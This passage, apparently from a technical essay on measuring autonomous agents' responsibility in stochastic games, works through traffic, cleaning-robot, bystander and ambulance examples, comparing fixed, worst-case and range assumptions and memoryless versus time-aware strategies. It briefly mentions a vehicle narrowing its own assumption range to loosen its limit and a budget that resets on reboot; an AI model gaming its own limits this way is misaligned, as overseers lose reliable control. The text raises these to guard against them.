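The vehicle can assume that the other driver's strategy is fixed. If *q* is 0.001, its share is 0.0005, which is below a cap of 0.1, so it can go. But if the signals fail and drivers start crossing with probability 0.4, its share rises to 0.2 and it exceeds the cap, perhaps without detecting the change. A limit based on fixed strategies can therefore fail when other agents change theirs.

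The vehicle could instead plan for the worst case, in which the other driver always runs the light. To keep its share at or below 0.1, it would have to wait at four out of every five green lights. With a cap of 0, it would never move. A worst-case limit holds whatever the other driver does, but it can rule out useful plans.

Parker and colleagues point out that attributing responsibility after the event requires full knowledge of everyone's strategies, which is hard to get when some of the agents are human. Considering every possible strategy in advance avoids this, but may leave no acceptable plan. In one of their examples, Anna, the cleaning robot, completes two jobs if her choice fits with what Ben does and neither if it doesn't. Either option could leave her responsible for two failures, so a limit of zero forbids both. If weak excuses count, the limit allows both and doesn't help her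 choose.

A compromise is to allow for a range of behaviour. If the vehicle can rely on *q* being at most 0.01, its share when it goes is at most 0.005. It can keep watching the crossing traffic and wait if drivers begin to run the light more often. The range should come from traffic records or an outside authority. A narrower range allows the vehicle to do more, so a vehicle that set its own range would have a reason to make it too narrow.

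Even a well-chosen range can fail if other agents respond to the vehicle's strategy. If the first vehicle at the icy junction always brakes, the second may learn that it can save time by not braking, which raises the crash probability from 0.12 to 0.2. A Nash equilibrium ensures only that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, so it does not protect the vehicle if several others change together or one makes a mistake.

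Worst-case reasoning can also make an agent's responsibility seem too small. In a version of Baier and colleagues' accident example, the first of four bystanders helps one of three victims and the others walk on. The fourth would have helped if the third had. With the others' strategies fixed, the third bystander could have saved both remaining victims by setting an example, so her causal value is ⅔ and the second and fourth bystanders have ⅙ each. The paper gives no strategic values for this version, but the second, third and fourth bystanders have ⅓ each, because any two of them could have guaranteed that everyone was saved. The third could not have guaranteed this alone, so her strategic value includes no extra responsibility for failing to set an example.

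### Deadlines and memory

Suppose an ambulance has ten minutes to cross a busy junction. While it waits, a safe gap appears each minute with probability 0.1, and the ambulance crosses when one does. It can instead force its way through, which succeeds half the time and otherwise ends in a crash that stops it for good. The bad outcome is failing to cross within the ten minutes.

The ambulance's best strategy is to wait for nine minutes and force its way through in the last. Unless the state includes the time remaining, a memoryless strategy must instead use the same probability of forcing its way through in every minute.

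| Strategy | Probability of not crossing in time |
|---|---|
| Always wait for a gap | 0.349 |
| Best memoryless strategy: force a way through with probability of about 0.04 each minute | 0.345 |
| Wait for nine minutes, then force a way through | 0.194 |

Mu and Najib's definition compares only memoryless strategies, so the best memoryless strategy has a share of 0. An ambulance that used this strategy would meet even a cap of 0, although it could have lowered the probability of failure by another 0.151 by keeping track of the time.

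*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) deals with this in games with a fixed number of steps by pairing each state with the number of steps left.

The same pairing lets a parametric model represent these strategies, despite Mu and Najib's doubts about using one for agents with memory. The model needs a separate set of action probabilities for each state and each number of steps left. The ambulance needs ten parameters instead of one, and a thousand-step problem could multiply the number of parameters by a thousand. Deadlines do not generally prevent automatic checking. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) gives exact methods for concurrent stochastic games when the number of steps is fixed and approximate methods when it is unlimited.

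Besides the time remaining, an agent applying the earlier remedies may need to remember how much of its budget it has spent, whether it declined to read a sensor, which helpers it created, and how often other drivers have run red lights. Parker and colleagues let strategies depend on the whole history, so their agents can use all this information, but their model has no probabilities. In a model with memoryless strategies, the designer must decide which of these facts to include in the state, and each one makes the model larger.

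The agent's record must also survive a restart. A vehicle that keeps its running total only in working memory regains its full budget whenever it reboots, and it then measures its responsibility from its state at that moment. The total should be stored where the vehicle can add to it but cannot erase it.
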